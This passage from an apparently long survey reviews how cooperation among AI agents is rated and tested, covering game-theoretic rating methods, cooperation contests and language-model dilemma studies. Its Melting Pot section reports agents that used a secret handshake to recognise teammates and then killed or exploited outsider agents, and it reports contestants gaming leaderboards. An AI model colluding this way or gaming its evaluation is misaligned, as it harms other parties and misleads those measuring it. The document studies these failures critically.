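However, the ratings can change abruptly. In a version of an example by Balduzzi and colleagues, agent 1 beats agent 2 in 82% of games, agent 2 beats agent 3 equally often, and agents 1 and 3 are almost even. If agent 3 wins 50.5% of its games against agent 1, the three form a cycle and are all rated 0. If agent 1 wins 50.5% instead, it beats both other agents, and agent 2's rating falls to about −1.5, which corresponds to winning 18% of the time. A few lucky games can therefore decide whether agent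 2 ties for first or comes last, so the ratings need confidence intervals at least as much as averages do.

The same method can rate agents on tasks, with one manager choosing agents and the other choosing the tasks hardest for them. Balduzzi and colleagues applied it to 20 entries on 54 Atari games, and the human player tied for first with the best programs. They inferred that the usual average had overstated the programs' ability because the collection contained many games that suited them.

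Choosing the hardest tasks causes a problem in cooperative games. Suppose several agents play with the three partners from the first example, and all earn more than 40 with partners 1 and 2. No agent can earn more than 40 with partner 3, so a manager who wants low scores always chooses partner 3, and the results with partners 1 and 2 don't count. Using regret or scaled scores reduces this problem, but again requires a ceiling, which is difficult to estimate.

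### Deviation ratings for games that are not zero-sum

Nash averaging is limited to two-player zero-sum games. Games with shared or partly conflicting interests, or with more players, can have several equilibria that imply different ratings, and computing even one can be impractical. Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, extended protection against copies to these games with a different kind of equilibrium. A traffic light gives an idea of how it works. A signal draws a combination of actions, one for each player, from a known distribution $\sigma$. The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player can expect to gain by ignoring the signal and always using the same strategy. The rating of a strategy $b$ is what player $p$ would gain on average by committing to it:

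$$r_p(b) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \sigma^*}\left[G_p(b, a_{-p})\right] - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \sigma^*}\left[G_p(a)\right]$$

$G_p$ is player $p$'s payoff, $a$ is the combination that the signal draws and $a_{-p}$ is the other players' part of it. At an equilibrium, no rating is above 0. To choose the distribution $\sigma^*$, the algorithm minimises the largest possible gain, fixes the ratings of the strategies that reach this limit and repeats this for the rest. Each step is a linear programme, which standard software solves efficiently.

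In the coordination game where two players get 10 each for matching and nothing otherwise, the signal assigns both players A half the time and B the other half. Following it earns 10. Always playing A or always playing B earns 5, so both conventions get a rating of −5. If a copy of A is added to each player's strategies, A's plain average over all opponents rises from 5 to 6.7 and B's falls to 3.3, so the plain average favours the convention with more copies even though the two are equally good. Both deviation ratings stay at −5.

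But deviation ratings can also give a good convention and a poor one the same rating. If matching on A still gives each player 10 but matching on B gives only 1, the algorithm selects a signal that assigns both players B ten times out of eleven, and A otherwise. A player who follows the signal averages 1.82, while one who always plays A or always plays B averages 0.91, so both actions are rated −0.91. The ratings measure how much a player would lose by leaving a stable arrangement, which may not reflect how well everyone does under it. A tester who wants to know which convention is better for a group must also compare the payoffs.

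Marris and colleagues tested whether the ratings are useful for selecting agents. They repeatedly removed the lowest-rated quarter of a small population of strategies and replaced it with random new ones. Selecting by either plain averages or deviation ratings moved the population closer to equilibrium in a zero-sum game, but only deviation ratings did so in a game that was not zero-sum. Average payoffs changed similarly under both methods.

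They also rated language models from 2024 on 18 tasks, using a game with three players. Two players each choose a model, and the third chooses a task that separates the two models as much as possible. Four models with different strengths tied for first place. One was best at generating code, for example, and another at summarizing. A user who mainly needs summaries has no reason to treat the four as equal. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) addresses this by finding a separate set of winners for each context. It still treats the comparison as a two-player zero-sum game, so it does not cover cooperation among several agents.

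The amount of data needed is a practical limit for larger groups. A game with four player slots and 20 candidate agents has 160,000 combinations, or 8,855 if the slots are interchangeable, and each combination needs enough episodes for a reliable average. Nash averaging and deviation ratings are designed to ignore copies of an agent, so they suit cases where the number of entries reflects only who submitted them. In a forecast of how a car will do on existing roads, however, a driving style that is ten times as common should count ten times as much.

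### Letting test partners vote

Voting methods treat each task or test partner as a voter that ranks the agents by their scores. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* gives the example of 57 Atari games that each provide one complete ranking. Only the order counts, so scores measured in soups, goals or berries don't need a common scale. With partners as voters, it also no longer matters if a partner limits how high any agent can score, because the best agent with partner 3 ranks first whether it earns 40 points or 400.

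The cost is that the size of a difference no longer counts. *ROTATE* reports the following scores with imitations of people in five Overcooked kitchens, as a share of what two copies of the imitation earn together:

| | Cramped Room | Asymmetric Advantages | Counter Circuit | Coordination Ring | Forced Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROTATE | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| CoMeDi | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.57 |

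If agents are ranked by how many kitchens they win, ROTATE beats CoMeDi three to two. This method gives CoMeDi's lead of 0.02 in Cramped Room the same weight as ROTATE's lead of 0.27 in Asymmetric Advantages. If ROTATE had scored slightly lower in Coordination Ring and Forced Coordination, CoMeDi would have won four to one, even though its worst score is much lower. Some of the small leads may be due to chance, since the confidence intervals overlap in four of the five kitchens.

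Votes can form cycles too. If one partner ranks the agents A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then a majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Copeland's method counts how many rivals each agent beats by majority, which leaves the three tied. Maximal lotteries, a rule closely related to Nash averaging, gives the agents probabilities such that no rival has a majority, on average, against an agent drawn with those probabilities. Adding a copy of an agent doesn't change the other agents' probabilities under maximal lotteries, but it can change the ranking under Copeland's method, because a copy of a weak agent adds a win for every agent that beats it.

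Protection against copied agents does not extend to copied voters. Ten nearly identical test partners still have ten votes, so that kind of partner still gets hidden extra weight. *Nash without Numbers* (2026) combines voting with an opponent that chooses the task weights. An earlier vote that weighted all Atari games equally had ranked a program called Rainbow first. Rainbow stayed first when the opponent chose the least favourable weights, which is stronger evidence than a win under equal weights.

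Different ranking rules can still produce different winners from the same results. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* describes a contest where this happened with the full field of entries, although the rules agreed on the top three finalists. Organizers should therefore choose the rule before they see the scores, and publish the full table of results so that others can apply a different rule.

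## Open contests as tests of cooperation

An open contest can produce behaviour that a single team writing its own bots or unit tests would miss, because it brings in many designers who think differently and have a reason to look for whatever the organizers overlooked. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* describes the varied entries in one such contest. One combined the former hostage negotiator Chris Voss's techniques with the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's principles for managing shared resources. Another rated every possible action by its potential losses, and a third repeated its opponents' statements in altered form to mislead them.

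Organizers can test every entry with the same background agents, which makes the scores easy to compare. They can also let the entries play one another, which exposes each to strategies the organizers did not write. However, each entry's score then depends on which others are in the contest.

### Axelrod's tournaments

In the 1980s, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each program played every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. Players got 3 points each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 5 points and the other got none. The first tournament had 14 entries and the second had 63, and tit-for-tat won both.

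Tit-for-tat never outscores its partner in a match, because it defects only after the partner has done so. It can win a tournament only if many entries cooperate with it and few let its rivals exploit them. In a field of mostly unconditional cooperators, a constant defector would have won by scoring 5 points a round against each of them.

Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving code to run again in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* and found that the actual field suited tit-for-tat. Entrants to the second tournament knew that tit-for-tat had won the first, and many wrote programs that resembled it or cooperated well with it. Luck also mattered, because some programs choose at random. Tit-for-tat won 63% of 25,000 reruns, and a more elaborate related program by Otto Borufsen won 31%.

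Knight and colleagues then added entries from a modern library of 209 other programs. Tit-for-tat won 177 (85%) of the 209 tournaments with one extra entry, 61% of those with three and 75% of those with four, so its success did not decline steadily as the field grew. But when all 272 programs played together, the best of the original entries, Borufsen's, came only 16th. The winner was a program trained by an evolutionary algorithm.

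Changing the rules had a similar effect. When the researchers reversed 1% of moves at random in the original field, Borufsen's program came tenth and tit-for-tat finished behind it. They note this comparison is a little unfair, because the entrants would have prepared for errors if the rules had included them.

### The 2023 Melting Pot contest

The organizers of the Melting Pot contest supplied the background agents, so no entry affected another's score. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 600 participants. Each team submitted a focal population for each of four substrates: the river-cleaning game Clean Up, a game of planting coloured berries, an eight-player version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and Territory, in which nine players claim walls and can also destroy walls and kill one another.

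| Phase | Scenarios | Teams | Episodes per scenario | What the teams could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 22 public ones | 73 | 4 | Study the background agents' code and submit twice a day |
| Practice | 12 of the 51 held-out ones | 23 | 20 | See their scores and revise their agents for ten days |
| Final | All 51 held-out ones | 23 | 80 | Choose up to three earlier submissions, of which the best counted |

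In each phase, eight teams beat the best baseline from the 2022 Melting Pot release. This does not show that the agents coped with unfamiliar bots as well as with familiar ones, because fifty teams left before the practice phase and the held-out scenarios were variations on the public ones. Trivedi and colleagues suspect that the two sets of scenarios were more alike than intended.

A set of hand-written policies, one for each substrate, had the highest overall score. The organizers attribute this to the games' simple rules, which let the designers see where their agents failed and correct the code. Any coordination rule in these policies came from what the designers learned over many submissions.

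The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes how these policies worked. In Territory, each focal agent begins by turning and firing its claiming beam in a fixed sequence. A neighbour that does not do the same must be a background agent. Focal agents that meet later also greet each other with the beam. A player that fires it more than eight times must be a background agent, since there are only eight other players to greet. The focal agents then hunt the background agents within reach, taking advantage of the delay before a background agent can fire again.

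This handshake is a private convention, like those that cross-play exposes, but here it raised the score. All the focal agents in an episode came from the same team, so they could recognize one another and exploit everyone else. Another team planned for its agents to identify themselves in the berry game by turning blue, an unpopular color. It had confused the codes for red and blue, noticed the mistake only on the last day, and did badly in that game.

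In one Clean Up scenario, the background agents began cleaning the river once a focal agent did. The focal agents lined up to recognize their own group, got the cleaning started, and then ate the apples while the background agents kept cleaning. According to the appendix, this was not necessarily antisocial, since the river still got cleaned.

Territory produced a clearer case of harm, in which two focal agents killed the only background agent and then shared the territory. Trivedi and colleagues found that teams with high focal returns often left the background agents with low ones, and that this was worst with hand-written policies.

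They drew three lessons:

1. Hand-written policies fitted the focal score more closely than trained ones did. The organizers had assumed that trained agents would not exploit the difference between focal and background players, and had not allowed for people who would write rules to do so.
2. Ranking the teams separately in each substrate would have stopped them from winning through a few excellent results. The top two teams did very well in some substrates and very badly in others. More varied final scenarios would also have helped.
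3. Several measures of social welfare would have discouraged antisocial behaviour better than the focal return alone.

### The 2024 Concordia Contest

Many of the same organizers moved the next contest to language-model agents. In Concordia, agents describe in ordinary language what they want to do, and a language-model program called the Game Master decides what happens. Every entry had to use the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. Teams could change only the code around it, such as the agent's memory, its calculations and the questions it had to answer before acting. This kept richer teams from buying an advantage, but the scores therefore measure what people could build around one model from 2024.

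The contest's five settings were a reality show with small strategic games, friends choosing a pub, merchants haggling over fruit, workers deciding whether to strike, and two villages negotiating an alliance against raiders. The contest attracted 197 participants, who made 878 submission attempts, and 25 teams entered a final agent. In the 14 held-out scenarios, the average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible result) to 1 (the highest). Only five agents were clearly better than a simple baseline called the rational agent.

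Before the contest, the organizers labelled each scenario with the skills they thought it required. Labels for persuasion, following conventions, negotiation, discouraging antisocial behaviour and coordination each lowered an agent's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. Persuasion was also the main skill that separated the best agents from the baseline.

These figures don't isolate the skills, because there were only five settings. In the organizers' list, only the reality show required agents to follow conventions, and only the pub setting required coordination. A low score in the pub setting could therefore be due to poor coordination or to anything else that makes choosing a pub difficult. Testing the same skill in several unrelated settings would help separate these causes.

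Several entrants reported that their agents had scored much higher in the development phase than in the final evaluation. The organizers suggest that these agents had become too specialized for the public scenarios. The evaluation may also have been harder, because some of its background populations were uncooperative, while all those in development were disposed to cooperate. Entrants also complained that the organizers changed the evaluation model during the contest. Running the unchanged rational agent in both phases under the final model would help distinguish these explanations. If its score fell as much as the entries' scores, harder scenarios would be the main cause.

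In a final round, the five leading entries and the rational agent played one another:

| Agent's main idea | First-round rank by Elo, of 26 | Final rank by Elo | Final rank by three voting rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find common ground without forgetting its own profit | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Model the other agents, then take a "trusted advisor's" view | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Avoid losses | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Consider the others' state of mind and avoid risk | 3 | 4 | 5 |
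| The rational baseline | 16 | 5 | 6 |
| Choose among several personalities to counter the opponents | 1 | 6 | 4 |

The first-round leader later came last of six by Elo, behind a baseline that had finished 15 places below it in the first round. It did better under the voting rules, so the evidence that it lost its lead is stronger than the evidence that it was the worst of the six. The top five first-round Elo ratings were only 26 points apart, so small differences could easily have changed their order. The partners had also changed by the later round, when all of them came from strong entries.

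Some entrants again tried to recognize agents like themselves. One looked for copies of itself to cooperate with, and another looked for possible colluders and changed its strategy when it found none. They ranked 20th and 23rd in the first round. Recognition did not bring the success it had brought in Melting Pot, but the low ranks don't show that it was useless, because these agents differed from their rivals in many other ways.

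### New tasks as well as new opponents

The Neural MMO competitions take place in a simulated world where 128 agents forage, fight and trade. *Benchmarking Robustness and Generalization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2023) describes an early competition, held in 2022, in which teams of agents faced opponents they had not met in training. The best entries mostly combined standard reinforcement learning with game-specific engineering.

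*The NeurIPS 2022 Neural MMO Challenge* (Liu, Suarez and colleagues, 2023) describes a later contest in 2022 that had two tracks. On one, an entry faced 15 teams that used the organizers' policies, and on the other it faced 15 rival entries. In the first stage against the organizers' policies, 22 participants came first in every match. In the next stage, against tougher policies trained by reinforcement learning, only three did. A perfect score against one set of opponents was therefore weak evidence of how an entry would do against another. The organizers also noticed that the same policy could perform differently on the two tracks.

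The 2023 competition also varied the tasks (Choe, Suárez and colleagues, 2025, *Results of the NeurIPS 2023 Neural MMO Competition on Multi-task Reinforcement Learning*). At the start of an episode, each agent received a task, such as reaching a place, acquiring an item or defeating another agent. There were 1,297 training tasks, many of them easy, like eating and drinking, and 63 harder evaluation tasks. The two sets overlapped by about 22% in the kind of condition the agent had to meet, but by only 2% when details such as the required level also counted.

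The organizers first ran each policy alone, in control of all 128 agents on four maps. They then put the best nine policies together on 256 held-out maps, each in control of 14 agents. The leading entries and the organizers' baseline completed these shares of their tasks:

| Entry | Alone | With rival entries |
|---|---|---|
| Takeru | 17.1% | 25.2% |
| Yao Feng | 16.6% | 24.9% |
| Saidinesh | 10.7% | 12.6% |
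| Mori | 8.8% | 10.6% |
| Jimyhzhu | 8.1% | 10.1% |
| Baseline | 6.0% | 6.4% |

The order stayed the same, which is some evidence that the ranking did not depend on one set of opponents. Choe and colleagues point out that a strong policy tested alone competes with many equally strong copies of itself, while most of its competitors among rival entries are weaker. The higher scores therefore do not mean that the agents coped better with strangers than with copies of themselves. The maps also changed between the two stages, so we can't tell from the table how much of the difference is due to the opponents.

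The 2023 contest was also a weaker test of cooperation than one might expect from the number of agents. Each agent pursued its own task, and both winning teams switched off the actions for giving items and gold to others because these actions rarely helped. Entrants who want the highest score have no reason to keep a cooperative ability that does not raise it.

The organizers checked the results unusually thoroughly, reading the top five teams' code and retraining each policy from scratch for eight hours. Four of the five teams kept their original rank. The other team did not quite reproduce its result, which the organizers attribute to an unstable training method rather than cheating.

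### Contests in 2025 and 2026

A larger contest for language-model agents took place in 2025. Wang, Thöni and colleagues (2026), in *MINDGAMES*, report on 944 agents from 76 teams, which played four games. The entrants first developed their agents on an open online ladder. The organizers then froze the entries, reset the ratings and ran a final evaluation. In many of the final games, somebody made an invalid move, and the consequences differed from game to game:

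| Game | Games with an error | Effect of an invalid move |
|---|---|---|
| Three-player Prisoner's Dilemma | 0% recorded | The program replaced it with cooperation |
| Colonel Blotto, in which two players divide troops between battlefields | 8.5% | One retry, then the game ended |
| Codenames, in which pairs communicate through one-word clues | 38.6% | An illegal clue ended the game at once |
| Secret Mafia, in which a hidden minority deceives the rest | 50.3% | Some errors were harmless, but repeated ones were fatal |

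In Secret Mafia, the top-ranked small model made an error in only 4 of its 130 games, but another player made one in 129 of them. An opponent's fatal error ended 61 games. Games that ended early lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with the usual 8 to 12, leaving little time for deception or detection. *MINDGAMES* therefore recommends treating a ranking as a measure of surviving other agents' failures when more than about 30% of games contain an error and the typical failure comes before the halfway point.

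In the Prisoner's Dilemma results, the program recorded cooperation whenever an agent could not write its move in the required form. Anyone using these records to measure cooperation would have to separate the cooperation agents chose from the cooperation the program filled in.

The contest also showed that training for particular opponents can help or harm performance. An 8-billion-parameter model, trained by reinforcement learning against a changing selection of opponents, won the general track in both the small-model and unrestricted divisions. In the unrestricted division, it finished ahead of a prompted GPT-5. Another team's trained agents became too specialized in particular troop allocations and always defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

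The organizers have kept a fixed set of the best 2025 entries that made few errors of their own, so that later agents can compete with that year's field. A new agent plays 198 games against them, and only its own rating changes. This makes scores from different years comparable, but it also lets designers practise against known opponents again.

The GLEE Competition ran online from August 1 to 29, 2026, with games of bargaining, negotiation and persuasion. Agents played live against other agents and human players, so entrants could not prepare for a fixed set of bots. The leaderboard showed the organizers' own models without ranking them. It ranked each account once, by its best agent, so that one entrant could not take several places. This still favors entrants who try many agents, because the highest of several ratings is partly due to luck.

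### Choices that decide what entrants optimize

Hidden scenarios stop entrants from tailoring their agents to the public ones only if the two sets differ substantially. If the public scenarios contain bots that retaliate after one or two defections, and the hidden ones contain bots that retaliate after three, a designer can easily guess the hidden behaviour. The contest would test more if the organizers kept an entire kind of behaviour out of the public set, such as partners who forgive after an apology. They would have to tell entrants that unfamiliar kinds of behaviour will appear, or the contest would mainly reward lucky guesses.

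Held-out scenarios become a weaker test as contestants get feedback on them. The Melting Pot teams saw their scores on 12 of the 51 held-out scenarios and could revise their agents in response, so almost a quarter of the final score came from scenarios that had already guided the designs. An average over the other 39 would have been a cleaner test of the same entries.

Repeated submissions also let entrants select for luck. Suppose one episode's score has a standard deviation of 0.4, so an average of four episodes has a standard deviation of $0.4/\sqrt{4} = 0.2$. An entrant who submits 20 equally good agents can expect the highest score to be about 1.87 standard deviations, or 0.37, above their true level. With 80 episodes and three submissions, as in the Melting Pot final, the expected excess is about 0.04. Limiting submissions to one a day, as the Concordia Contest did during development,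 slows this selection, but running more episodes makes each score depend less on luck.

Scoring the background agents as well, as Leibo and colleagues proposed, can reveal harm that even the total return misses. In an invented version of the Territory case, three players earn 10 each when they share the space. If two of them kill the third and divide its share, they earn 15 each:

| | Sharing | After the attack |
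|---|---|---|
| Focal return per agent | 10 | 15 |
| Background return | 10 | 0 |
| Total return | 30 | 30 |

The focal return rises by half and the total does not change, so a contest that added up everyone's returns would not penalize the attack. But organizers can't penalize every fall in the background return. Two of the four public Territory scenarios included aggressors, and an agent defending itself may justifiably lower an aggressor's return. In the other two, the background agents did nothing, so attacking them could not be self-defense. A harm score therefore has to account for how the background agents behave.

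Averaging across environments can make specialization pay, as it did for the top two Melting Pot teams. Here are three invented teams:

| | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 | Game 4 | Average score | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 2.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| Team B | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.05 | 1.25 |
| Team C | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 2.25 |

Team A has the highest average score because of one game, although it comes last in the other three. Ranking the teams within each game puts it last overall. Organizers who also care about the size of a lead can publish the separate scores and set a minimum for each game. Trivedi and colleagues checked their result with the interquartile mean over episodes, which left the order unchanged. This check guards against a few unusual episodes, but not against a team that does consistently well in one substrate and badly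 in another.

### Skill at the contest

Contest results may reflect skill at winning the contest rather than skill at cooperating. Entrants in the Concordia Contest watched the leaderboard and adapted to whatever was working, and a few gave their agents obscure names so that rivals could not guess their methods. One Neural MMO entrant recommended searching for lucky random seeds, and admitted that this raises the score without making the model more capable. Measurement may not even be a contest's main purpose. The Cooperative AI Foundation states in *Concordia Contest* that the contest's primary goal is to build a community of researchers who work on cooperation among language models.

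The objection is strongest where the winning method depends on an arrangement that would not exist elsewhere. The Territory handshake needs several agents from the same team in one episode, and a car maker's fleet might well provide that. But it also needs outsiders who never learn the signal, which rivals on the road could copy. By contrast, an agent that finds common ground with strong rivals it has never met shows an ability that could be useful outside the contest. The Concordia final gives some evidence of this, though only from one model and a very small field.

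Organizers can test the objection by moving the entries into conditions that nobody designed them for. They could replace all but one of a team's focal agents with agents from other teams, so that no teammate is left to answer the handshake. If the team keeps its rank, its agents probably do not depend on recognizing one another. Organizers can also test the next contest's rules before it opens by rescoring the old winners with the new measures of harm. If the agents that killed the outsider still come first, the new rules need more work.

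## Testing cooperation among language-model agents

Every team in the Concordia Contest had to build on the same small language model. Outside a contest, each user picks a model and writes a prompt, the text that describes the task and the goal. The agent has usually never practised with its partners. How it coordinates depends on the model's general training and the prompt, so switching models gives the other agents a new partner, and editing one sentence of the prompt may do the same.

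In *Not a Monolith*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) measured how much the choice of model can matter. Four Chinese models each wrote descriptions of aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. One other model turned all the descriptions into code, so the four models' programming skills did not affect the comparison. Qwen3-Max's aggressive strategies never cooperated, while GLM-5.1's cooperated in 28% of rounds even when playing one another. In simulated populations that began with equal numbers of each kind and in which successful strategies spread, aggressive strategies took over in 1% of runs for Qwen3-Max and 9% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Qwen3-Max's aggressive strategies rarely won because other strategies quickly stopped cooperating with them.

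The prompt can matter just as much. In Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, two agents bid for shares of a resource worth 2 points and pay what they bid. Equal bids split the resource evenly, so each agent gains 0.5 points after paying if both bid 0.5, and 0.9 points if both bid 0.1. Agents prompted to maximize their profit in the current round settled on bids of 0.5, the equilibrium. Other agents were told in their prompt that lower bids would help everyone, and that they should match low bids and punish high ones. These agents came close to the best joint result. Because the researchers wrote this strategy into the prompt, the experiment does not show that the agents would have found it themselves.

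### Recalled games

The Prisoner's Dilemma and similar games appear often in the text that language models learn from, so an agent may repeat a well-known answer instead of working out what the payoffs favour. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested twelve models for this by changing the payoffs of familiar experiments. All twelve were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card.

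In the ultimatum game, one player offers the other a share of 100 points. If the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything, yet people often reject offers below about a third. In Bin Tareaf's altered version, a player who rejects gets 40 points, so rejecting any lower offer earns more. R1-Distill, the only model with special training in reasoning, was also the only one that consistently rejected offers up to 37 and accepted those of 40 or more. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, so its cut-off was near the usual human one rather than at 40. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, including 10 points when rejecting would have earned it 40.

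Bin Tareaf also changed the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma so that cooperating always gave the higher payoff. Qwen3-32B cooperated in all of the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of the final ones. Players of the ordinary game have a reason to defect at the end, when nobody can retaliate, but that reason was absent here. A likely explanation is that the model was recalling the ordinary game. Asking a model whether it recognizes a game cannot replace changing the payoffs, because the models' answers did not predict how they played.

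Prompt details that carry no information can also affect cooperation. When Bin Tareaf listed the same two actions in the opposite order, Qwen3-14B's cooperation rate fell by 58 percentage points. A researcher who changes both the partner and the wording could mistake a drop like this for a failure to cooperate with unfamiliar partners.

### Six agents in four dilemmas

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared several arrangements that could lead self-interested agents to cooperate. Their six agents used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning switched on and one without. The prompts told each agent to maximize its own points in four games:

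- *Prisoner's Dilemma.* The payoffs are those of the tit-for-tat example: 2 points each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 3 and 0 if only one player defects.
- *Traveler's Dilemma.* Two players each name a price from $2 to $5. If they name the same price, both receive it. Otherwise both receive the lower price, plus $2 for the player who named it and minus $2 for the other.
- *Trust game.* One player decides whether to invest, and the other whether to share the return.
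- *Public goods game.* Each of three players keeps 1 point or pays it into a pot. The pot grows by half, and all three share it equally.

Every combination of agents played each game three times under most of the arrangements, and the study covered more than 50,000 decisions. Tewolde and colleagues scaled the payoffs so that a game scores 0% when everyone defects and 100% when everyone cooperates. An average of 1.59 points in the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, becomes 59%.

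| Arrangement | What it adds | Share of the attainable gain |
|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | Nothing: the agents play once | 7% |
| Repetition | The same players meet again and see their last three rounds | 59% |
| Changing partners, short record | Players see their new partner's recent rounds with others | 32% |
| Changing partners, long record | Players also see the records of the partner's earlier partners | 23% |
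| Mediation | Players may let a mediator with a published rule move for them | 70% |
| Contracts | Players may agree on payments that depend on their actions | 80% |

Without a mechanism, all the agents except GPT-4o defected almost every time. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games and earned less than it would have if everyone had defected.

The agents wrote the mediators' rules and the contracts themselves and voted on which to use. A good rule for a mediator in the Prisoner's Dilemma is to cooperate if both players delegate and to defect if only one does. A player who delegates then gets 2 points if the partner also delegates, and never gets less than by defecting. A contract could require a lone defector to give the cooperator 2 points. The defector would then keep 1 point instead of 3, so cooperating would be better whatever the partner did. One well-designed proposal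 was often enough to get the whole group to cooperate.

Contracts can also shift income between the players. With contracts, the group earned 80% of the cooperative payoff on average, but the version of Gemini without reasoning earned 114% and Claude earned only 56%.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all these mechanisms can make cooperation an equilibrium, provided that in repeated games another round is likely enough. The differences between the mechanisms therefore come from how the agents used them. But mutual defection remains an equilibrium, so an agent that expects others to defect is not making a mistake by defecting as well.

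The drop in cooperation from 59% to 32% may be due to the change of partners or to the change in what agents know about them. An agent with a fixed partner sees how that partner treated it and what the agent itself did beforehand. An agent with changing partners has to judge a stranger by the stranger's games with others, where a defection may have been a justified punishment. To separate these effects, researchers could let each agent play several fixed partners in parallel and show it only how each partner treated the others. If cooperation fell as much as before, the cause would be the second-hand record rather than the change of partners.

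The average was lower with the long record than with the short one, although the long record should help an agent recognize justified punishment. The margins of uncertainty, 14 points for the short record and 10 for the long one, are too wide to show that the extra information did harm. Other results suggest that the agents had trouble using records at all. They cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no history. In additional tests with the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation with changing partners tended to rise when another round became less likely, even though agents had less reason to protect a reputation.

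### When better-scoring agents gain ground

Users may abandon agents that score badly, which changes the partners everyone else meets. Replicator dynamics is a standard model of this process. In its simplest step-by-step form, the share $x_i$ of agent type $i$ grows or shrinks according to how its payoff $f_i$ compares with the population's average:

$$x_i' = x_i \, \frac{f_i}{\sum_j x_j f_j}$$

Suppose half of a population uses tit-for-tat and half always defects, with the payoffs from the earlier five-round example. Tit-for-tat earns 7, defectors earn 6 and the average is 6.5. After one step, tit-for-tat's share rises to $0.5 \times 7/6.5 = 53.8\%$. The next step uses the payoffs at this new mix, where tit-for-tat's lead has grown from 1 point to 1.15. If tit-for-tat had started at 10%, below its break-even share of 25%, one step would have reduced its share to 8.9%.

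Tewolde and colleagues started with a population split equally among the six agents and ran 1,000 steps of selection. The population's average payoff rose to 99.2% of the cooperative level with repetition, 99.9% with contracts and 100% with mediation. Without a mechanism, it fell from 7% to 2%, because selection removed the agents whose cooperation had raised the average. They did not run this calculation for changing partners, where scores are not tied to particular match-ups.

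Selection also changed which agents did well. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B had the second-highest payoff at first but the second-lowest at the end. Much of its early payoff had apparently depended on agents that then became rare. The two versions of Gemini 3 Flash did best overall, and one of them had or tied for the best average rank by deviation ratings under every mechanism for which the researchers calculated them.

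These results show that cooperation can survive selection among these six agents, but not that the final population could resist an outsider, because replicator dynamics only changes the shares of agents already present. If the survivors would also cooperate with a partner that never cooperates in return, a seventh agent designed to exploit them could spread. A harder test would add such an agent at the end and run the process again. Another would vary the starting shares, since the tit-for-tat example shows that they can determine the outcome.

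### Cooperation that does not adjust

An agent may cooperate because it benefits from doing so, or because it contributes a fair share whatever the circumstances. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) distinguished between these explanations with a game in which six players try to avert a disaster. Each player starts with 40 units and adds 0, 2 or 4 units to a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the final total is below 120, everyone loses all their remaining units with probability $p$.

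A player whose group reaches the target through equal contributions keeps 20 units. If nobody contributes, each player has a probability $p$ of losing all 40 units and so keeps an average of $40(1-p)$. This average is 36 units when $p$ is 10% and 4 units when $p$ is 90%. Contributing is better for the group when $p$ is above one half.

Groups of identical agents hardly responded to this difference. Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 contributed about 20 units each at every risk above zero. Strong risk aversion could explain contributing at a risk of 10%. But Qwen3-235B, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 also contributed about as much when the risk was zero, as did Grok 4.20, even though there was no disaster to prevent.

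In a version of the prompt with neutral wording, adding a sentence saying that only the agent's own cash mattered cut Claude Haiku 4.5's payment at zero risk from 18 units to 0.3. At a risk of 10%, it still paid 19.8. When the researchers asked separately which plan had the higher average payoff, it and the Gemini and GPT models mostly chose correctly. Their contributions still hardly changed with the risk, so an agent's answers about a game are not a reliable guide to how it will play.

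Groups of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and groups of Grok 4.20 had the same success rate because both always reached the target. But Grok's groups kept contributing after the pool was full and were left with an average of only 5 units each, compared with 20 for Gemini's. Qwen3-235B usually contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last, so its groups almost always fell short.

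Huynh and colleagues then mixed the models. A group of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached the target in only 11 of 30 games, because paying exact fair shares leaves no reserve if one player skips the last payment. A single Grok agent paid enough extra to rescue five Qwen agents in most games, although the same habit of overpaying wasted money in groups made up only of Grok agents.

The mixed groups also show a limit of replicator dynamics, which assumes a population so large that one agent's choices do not affect its rivals' average payoff. Huynh and colleagues simulated selection in small populations. When six agents formed a single group, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, because everyone in a group faces the same disaster and the agent that pays least keeps the most. With 30 agents in randomly mixed groups, selection favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk, because a Qwen agent's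 missed payments hurt its own groups but left many others unharmed. The favoured model switched from Qwen to Gemini at a population of seven or eight.

### Mixed groups with and without a manager

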